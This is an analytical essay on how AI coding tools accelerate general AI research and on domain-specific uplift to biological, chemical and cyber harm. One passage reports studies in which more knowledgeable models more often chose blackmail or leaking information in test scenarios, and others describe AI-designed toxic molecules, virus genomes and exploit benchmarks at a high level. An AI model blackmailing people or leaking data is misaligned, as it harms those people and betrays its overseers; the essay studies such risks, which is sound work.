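Unlike a better robotaxi, a better programming tool immediately helps people who train language models, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing software. Coding tools also contribute to general research because computers can check much of the code they produce, and laboratories can use those checks to train general models. In addition, the companies that build general models sell many of these tools, so they receive customers' payments directly. All three connections have weak points, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

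### Money from coding customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It spent $8.95 billion, 55% of that revenue, on computing and infrastructure.

Coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, though its exact share is uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for carrying out many-step programming tasks without constant direction, at $2.5 billion a year. It put Anthropic's share of the coding market among businesses at 54%. Anthropic's total sales were running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, so Claude Code made up about 18%. The site also gives a share of 50 to 60% for later in the spring,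 but cites no source.

The true share in February was probably above 18%, because companies that sell their own coding assistants also pay for access to Claude. Customers who pay by usage supplied $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Laboratories also differ in how much people use their products for programming. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were about programming.

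Even at 18%, coding would have brought Anthropic about $2.9 billion in the first half of 2026. NVIDIA earned less than that from all its automotive customers in a full year, and only a small part of what those customers paid could have helped general research.

Not all the coding revenue pays for research either. Some of the $8.95 billion went to running Claude for customers, and during a chip shortage, the chips used for that can't also train the next model. Reuters calculates that Amazon and Google keep about 16 cents of each dollar they collect from reselling Claude through their cloud services.

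It is also unclear how much research would have stopped without the revenue. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With that reserve, it could have paid for research for years without selling a coding tool. But investors supplied the money partly because sales were growing so quickly. Coding revenue therefore probably matters most as evidence that general models can pay for themselves.

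### Code that a computer can check

Software is an unusually good source of problems for reinforcement learning. A developer can take a real bug from a public project, ask a model to fix it, and run the project's own tests on the result. This doesn't require human graders or physical trials like those for self-driving taxis.

Progress in general models sped up when laboratories adopted this kind of training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capabilities index. It found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration on three of four measures. The timing doesn't prove the cause, and coding can explain only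 part of the acceleration, because mathematics also offers answers that a program can check.

Tests miss much of what makes software useful. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. A model that learns only to pass tests may write code that is hard to maintain or solves the wrong problem.

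Laboratories could do this training without selling coding tools, because they can build exercises from public code. But customers supply longer and messier problems. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, which analysed about 400,000 sessions. Where privacy rules and contracts allow it, laboratories can learn what the tests leave out from records of where users had to step in.

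### The current software time horizon

In METR's comparison of domains, AI models' time horizon grew much faster for software than for driving. In March 2024, the best Claude model had a 50% horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks. The latest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable figures above that.

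Estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). One reason is that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show its upper limit. Another is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

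METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which work inside an AI lab often lacks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's published records of their own staff's use of AI. Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR tasks of about four hours. On real work, AI reached 80% only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

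Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who have never seen the project, while an expert on that project might finish up to ten times sooner. But Naam estimates that benchmark-based forecasts for the latest models overstate the real figures by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, so the choice of people can't explain the whole gap. Much of AI research apparently remains harder for AI than METR's tasks suggest.

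### AI-written code at the laboratories

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Alphabet says that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more work gets done, since a model may write what an engineer would have written anyway. A more informative figure from Anthropic is that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their value.

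When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. In April 2026, it also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists these fixes among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI, so they did not save four years of planned work.

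### Trials and surveys of developers

The best-designed study of AI coding tools found that they slowed people down. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure:

1. The developers chose 246 real tasks from their own lists, most of which would take an hour or two.
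2. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
3. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.
4. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported their times. METR compared these with the predictions.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, yet they thought it had made them 20% faster. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 40%, as Domenic, a participant, notes. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

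Random assignment makes the result strong evidence about those developers and tools, but the result can't be applied to current research because the trial tested people who already knew their projects extremely well, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. The error in the developers' own estimates matters more now, because most later evidence relies on people's reports of their own productivity.

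METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefited most declined, the trial would underestimate the benefit. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, although participants in the earlier trial had also liked tools that slowed them down.

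METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The typical answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, given in hindsight, and 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Anthropic's staff are more optimistic. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic values its AI as highly as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings. Redwood considers that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos,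 estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times.

### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Research also involves choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other steps soon take up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the steps happen one after another, the overall speedup is:

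*S* = 1 / Σ (*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of the original time that step *i* took, and *s*ᵢ is how many times faster that step has become. To illustrate the limit with invented numbers, suppose a project used to take 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 40 running experiments on the laboratory's chips, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

| Change | Length of project | Speedup |
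|---|---|---|
| Coding takes 19% longer, as in METR's trial | 108 days | 0.93 |
| Coding is 8 times faster | 65 days | 1.54 |
| Coding is 8 times faster, but checking the code adds 10 days | 75 days | 1.33 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 60 days | 1.67 |
| Coding is 8 times faster and judgement twice as fast | 55 days | 1.82 |
| Coding is 8 times faster, judgement and experiments twice as fast | 35 days | 2.86 |

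Even instant coding can't double the speed of this project. Code review is already a limit at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. Anthropic now also uses an automated reviewer. A test on past incidents suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

The formula is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that a project always needs the same amount of code. When code becomes cheap, researchers may write extra tools or test an idea more thoroughly, and so get more from each experiment. Economists often describe this kind of partial substitution with the equation:

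*Y* = *C*^*f* × *N*^(1−*f*)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is code, *N* is everything else and *f* is coding's original share of the work. If *f* is 0.4 and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3. If half the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of 1.7.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies economic models of this general type to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code (Kwa, 2026). If each line is as useful as it was before 2025, he calculates, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher produces. Others at METR disagree. Under a strict bottleneck, a researcher who had spent half the time on other work and wrote only the code they needed could at most double the amount of code, as a comment on Kwa's post notes. So either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it has little value.

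A laboratory's progress may also rise less than each researcher's output, because the researchers share the same chips. If they can all prepare twice as many experiments, half of the experiments may have to wait.

Judgement may not remain a fixed limit. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had followed an unhelpful lead and had Claude models suggest what to do instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model available in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But where the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so AI was useful for a second opinion well before it could choose the direction of research.

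### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5, gives the most direct estimate of the overall effect. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

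The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

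If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies this by about 1.7. AI would then add about 24 days of progress each month, measured at the old pace. The earlier calculation for a year of driving companies' chip purchases gave 9 hours. The first figure describes a single laboratory's models and the second describes the arrival of general AI, but the difference between them is much larger than the uncertainty in either.

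METR's estimate could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, since a laboratory can also spend more on staff and experiments.

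Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than the staff polls, in which users of the strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times normal. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Its team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

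In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the latest gains came from unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the spring. A laboratory can therefore get the research benefit of a coding model without releasing it to customers. A ban on selling coding tools would reduce the laboratory's income and its exposure to real problems, but its own researchers could keep using the tools.

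### AlphaEvolve and later attempts to speed up training

Google has published some of the few direct measurements of a coding system improving the means of building general AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger et al., 2025) describes an agent that uses Gemini models to rewrite programs. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini proposes changes, the scoring program tests them, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes.

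Google applied it to several parts of its own operations:

- **Data centres.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- **Gemini training.** A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made that part of the calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- **Running models.** AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, by about 32%.
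- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a coming version of Google's AI chip. Other design software later caught the same improvement independently, so Google would probably have had it anyway.

The drop from 23% to 1% follows from the bottleneck formula because the calculation that AlphaEvolve improved took up only a small part of the training run. At the earlier rate of about 3 days for each 1% of compute, a 1% saving in training would put Google at most 3 days ahead. Google's engineers might also have found some of this saving themselves. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed for that work from months to days, which freed them for other things. This is clearly feedback from a general model to its own successor, but the effect is small.

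More recent agents have also made modest gains when starting from code that people have already improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

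METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. It then calculated the largest budget at which an agent gets better results than people for the same money. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still the better choice for a large effort.

AI can achieve much larger speedups on less optimised code. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would speed up far less. AI can quickly make the easy improvements to a new program, but leading laboratories have already made most of those in their main training code.

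### The same tests in other sectors

The three features that make software important to general AI are less common elsewhere.

| Sector | Do AI researchers use what it produces? | Can a computer check the results? | Does the revenue reach general laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, every day | Often, though tests miss poor design | Yes, where laboratories sell the tools |
| Chip design | Yes, but only after the chip is made | Largely, through simulation and formal checks | Mostly no, except at companies such as Google that do both |
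| Mathematics | Sometimes | Yes, if the proof is in a form that a computer can read | Little, because few customers pay for proofs |
| Medicine | No | Rarely, since many results depend on patients | Only where hospitals and drug companies buy general-purpose models |
| Driving | No | Partly, in simulation | Rarely; Waymo loses money, though Tesla has invested in xAI |

Chip design comes closest to software because every general AI laboratory depends on chips, but improvements take much longer to reach the laboratories. A laboratory can use a faster training program the same afternoon, but it can't use a better circuit until the next generation of chips has been designed and manufactured.

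Mathematics is a good source of training problems, but a new theorem seldom makes training cheaper, and few customers would pay for one.

Medicine could still bring AI laboratories a great deal of money if hospitals pay for general-purpose models. But no amount of computing can quickly show what a drug does over decades of use. A medical AI may be extremely valuable to patients and still give developers of the next general model almost nothing but revenue.

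## How much advances in one domain add to dangerous capabilities

Advances in one domain can add to dangerous capabilities whether or not they make AI more general. Software for designing medicines may be able to propose poisons even if it can do nothing else. A general-purpose model that gets better at ordinary programming may also get better at breaking into computers.

### Measuring uplift

The usual measure is uplift, or how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means they have. Suppose someone would succeed with probability *p*₀ using search engines, textbooks and existing software, and with probability *p*₁ if they also had the new tool. Researchers report uplift as the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ or the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. The two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is a threefold uplift, but it adds only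 one success per 500 attempts.

Uplift also depends on who has the tool. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. A model that explains what every specialist already knows may help a novice a great deal without helping a specialist at all. Once several similar models are on the market, one more adds little for anyone, because people can already use the others.

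A domain can raise uplift through direct misuse, when someone turns one of its specialised tools to a harmful purpose. It can also do so through a general gain, when work in the domain makes a general-purpose model more capable and people use that model for harm. For small changes, the total is roughly:

Δ*U* ≈ Δ*U*(tool) + (d*U*/d*G*) × Δ*G*

Δ*U*(tool) is the uplift from the specialised tool, Δ*G* is how much the domain adds to general capability, and d*U*/d*G* is how fast uplift rises as general models improve. The earlier feedback estimates apply only to Δ*G*. If a year of chip purchases by self-driving companies brings general AI forward by 9 hours, it also brings the dangerous abilities of general models forward by about 9 hours. A domain with a small Δ*G* can still be dangerous, because its Δ*U*(tool) may be large.

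### Design tools in biology and chemistry

The best-known demonstration of direct misuse comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had taken a system that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of them.

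The system had no general capability, so it shows that a narrow tool can be open to serious misuse. It doesn't show how much the tool would help someone trying to cause harm, because people can already look up the known weapons and the unfamiliar molecules were only predictions.

AI models that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures, as Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The slides present a 2025 index from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Their researchers found more than 1,000 AI-enabled biological tools, picked out 57 of the most advanced and rated what each could contribute to misuse. They placed 13, or 23%, in the group of greatest concern. Eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download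 them.

These ratings are judgements of what a tool could contribute and don't come from trials with people, so they help identify which tools deserve attention but don't measure how many more people could cause harm. RAND has since started a follow-up, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 biological tools in one survey had any safeguards.

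Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learned from genomes across all domains of life, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so it performed poorly on such viruses while remaining useful elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect only bacteria.

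Leaving out data can therefore remove a hazardous ability without ruining the rest of a specialised model. This protection is limited because Evo 2's weights are public, so other developers can train it further on their own data. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model can do this kind of design if its developers fine-tune it on the right biological data. The size of a training run is therefore a poorer guide to danger in biology than in general AI.

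### Obstacles between a design and actual harm

A design harms nobody until someone has made it, confirmed that it works and produced enough of it without being stopped. If a project needs *n* steps and the chance of completing step *i* is *q*ᵢ, given success so far, the chance of completing all of them is:

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A specialised tool can add far more to an expert's chance of success than to a novice's, as an invented example shows. In a task with four steps that must all succeed, a novice with a 20% chance at each step succeeds 0.16% of the time. A tool that made one step certain would raise this to 0.8%, so the novice would still fail more than 99 times in 100. An expert with an 80% chance at three steps and a 20% chance at the fourth succeeds about 10% of the time. Using the same tool for the weak step would raise this to 51%. Both become five times as likely to succeed,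 but the expert gains 41 percentage points and the novice less than one.

A general model can help a little at every step. If it doubled the novice's chance of success at each step, the chance of completing them all would rise 16-fold, to 2.6%, which is more than the specialised tool achieved by solving one step completely. Gains may not multiply like this in practice, because a person who struggles with one step will often struggle with the others.

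The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work found that they mostly fail with or without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

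| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant. The result for all three core tasks is weak evidence on its own because it rests on nine successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase. After the main results were in, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

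The AI group also got further, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight.

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. AI also helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as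 accurate as those with only the internet. The difference between the studies suggests that much of the laboratory novices' difficulty was in handling equipment and materials.

The laboratory result is also more than a year old, and models have improved since. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, reports that leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and that their scores are still rising. A repeat of the trial might find a clear effect. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* raises another objection, that uplift to experts matters more and arrives earlier. The invented example supports this for each attempt, since the expert gained far more from the same tool. But there are many more novices, so a small gain for each of them could matter as well.

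A large uplift in laboratory skill might produce a smaller rise in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasts are opinions that nobody can test by experiment. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly converts uplift into risk using historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting, because nobody can tell from test scores alone how many people would try to cause harm or how often they would succeed.

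### General models that design proteins

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. This weakens the distinction between chatbots and biological design tools, which much policy discussion treats as separate problems. Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells, and their shape influences what they do. Designing one usually involves choosing a three-dimensional shape and then finding a sequence of chemical building blocks that folds into it. Until now, researchers have mostly used a different specialised model for each step.

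In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five medically important proteins and the place on each where a new, small protein should attach. It wrote code that generated the new proteins' shapes. A specialised model then proposed their sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates and found that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Successes ranged from one for one target to 18 for another.

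GPT-6 also did some of the sequence work. In a separate test, it redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their targets. This was easier because the model started from antibodies that already worked.

Computer tests allow a more direct comparison with specialised systems. The table combines figures from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

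| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% success | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% accuracy | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence, where 1 is a perfect match | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general model was clearly better at two of the tasks and far worse at the third. OpenAI acknowledges that the original RFdiffusion study reported a higher share of designs that bound, although such shares depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates first. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce designs from their training data.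 OpenAI counters that, for one new structure, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

According to UA.News, Xinming Tu, a researcher at the biology company Phylo, found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than language models trained specifically on proteins.

General models can also operate specialised tools or rebuild them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* examined the risks of combining agents with such tools. A general agent that can choose, install and run the right tool reduces the expertise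 a person needs to use it.

Specialised and general tools still have different abilities on some tasks, such as predicting a whole structure, but their abilities now overlap in other parts of biology. It is less certain how much this adds to the danger. A protein that binds to a medical target is far from being a weapon, and nine out of ten of the designs failed even though specialised software had helped to select them. But an advance in general reasoning can now improve biological design even if nobody set out to build a biological tool.

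### How closely hazardous knowledge tracks general capability

If dangerous knowledge rises whenever a model becomes more capable, any domain that improves general models adds to danger, however harmless its own purpose. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the two rise together. Their main interest was whether tests that claim to measure safety really measure general capability, but they also included a test of hazardous knowledge. They proceeded as follows:

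1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They adjusted each test's scores to have the same average and spread, and put them in a table *B* with one row for each model.
3. They found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, *PC*₁. It captured about 71% of the variation.
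4. They gave each model *i* a capabilities score, (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, and compared the ranking of models by this score with their ranking on the test of hazardous knowledge.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation. When no two models tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If two tests rank five models identically except for one swapped pair of neighbours, ρ is 0.9.

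The hazard test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues gave models lower scores for more hazardous knowledge, so their correlations with capability were negative. The table reverses the signs, so a high number means that more capable models tended to answer more of the questions correctly.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
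|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations for hazardous knowledge are about as high as those for ordinary tests of ability. The science test GPQA had a correlation of 0.78 with the capabilities score, and the reading test QuALITY had a correlation of 0.89.

The result has important limits. The models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time, and big models beat tiny ones at almost everything. The capabilities score also included medical and general-knowledge questions, which overlap with the biology in the hazard test, WMDP. WMDP measures textbook knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, as substantially more informative about real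 risk.

Newer evidence fits the general pattern, though it doesn't repeat the same calculation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median is 0.79 for tests of the same type and still 0.68 for tests of different types, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that including models from widely different dates raises these correlations. SecureBio combines its biology scores into an index using Epoch AI's method for general capability, and that index has also kept rising.

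The leading models now perform similarly on practical tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with the top five within one percentage point of each other, while human experts scored 31%. This knowledge is therefore no longer confined to one company's model, and removing any one of these models from the market would reduce uplift only slightly.

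More capable models aren't necessarily safer or more willing to help with harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models choose unsafe actions when they have the means, and found that this tendency was only weakly related to general capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that how much a model knows about hazardous biology may be independent of how often it refuses dangerous requests. Developers can therefore influence a model's behaviour separately from its capability.

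However, correlations between tests of behaviour can change a lot when more models are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tests of how safely AI agents behave. One measures how well models tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and another measures how much of a harmful task they will carry out. Across seven models, a correlation of −0.64 suggested that models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found that models with more academic knowledge tended to behave worse in invented scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information (the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44).

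Developers can also remove some hazardous knowledge from a general model while leaving most of its other abilities intact. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method that lowered scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving general performance. This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge and general ability can be partly separated, even though they normally rise together. But a lower score can't prove that a model entirely lacks the dangerous ability, and a developer who trains against one test may lower the score without removing the danger.

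These correlations don't show which training produced the hazardous knowledge. Larger models are usually trained on more text of every kind, including biology, so the pattern could arise even if training in one domain added nothing to knowledge of another. Meta's Code World Model, built mainly for programming, provides a partial check. Meta tested it for chemical and biological risks before making it public, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Strong coding skills don't seem to bring dangerous biological ability with them at that level, though they are much more closely connected to hacking.

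### Where hacking ability comes from

Fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding the flaw. Both require a model to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do in unusual conditions and test that prediction. Training a model to program better therefore also trains many of the skills an attacker needs.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security flaws. It attributed this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and said the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

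The company's account is plausible, because gains in reasoning can spread to related skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning in other subjects, the models' coding improved as well. But the account rests on the company's description of its own training, which outsiders can't check without seeing the training data. Ordinary collections of programming problems contain many real security bugs, and a model can learn from them even if nobody chose them for that purpose. A decisive experiment would train two copies of a model, one of them on data with everything related to security removed, and compare their hacking ability.

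The increase in dangerous capabilities is better documented than its cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the Critical threshold for computer security, the highest level in the company's risk framework. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, another test of the same skill. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that apply to customers, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary user can get from the model.

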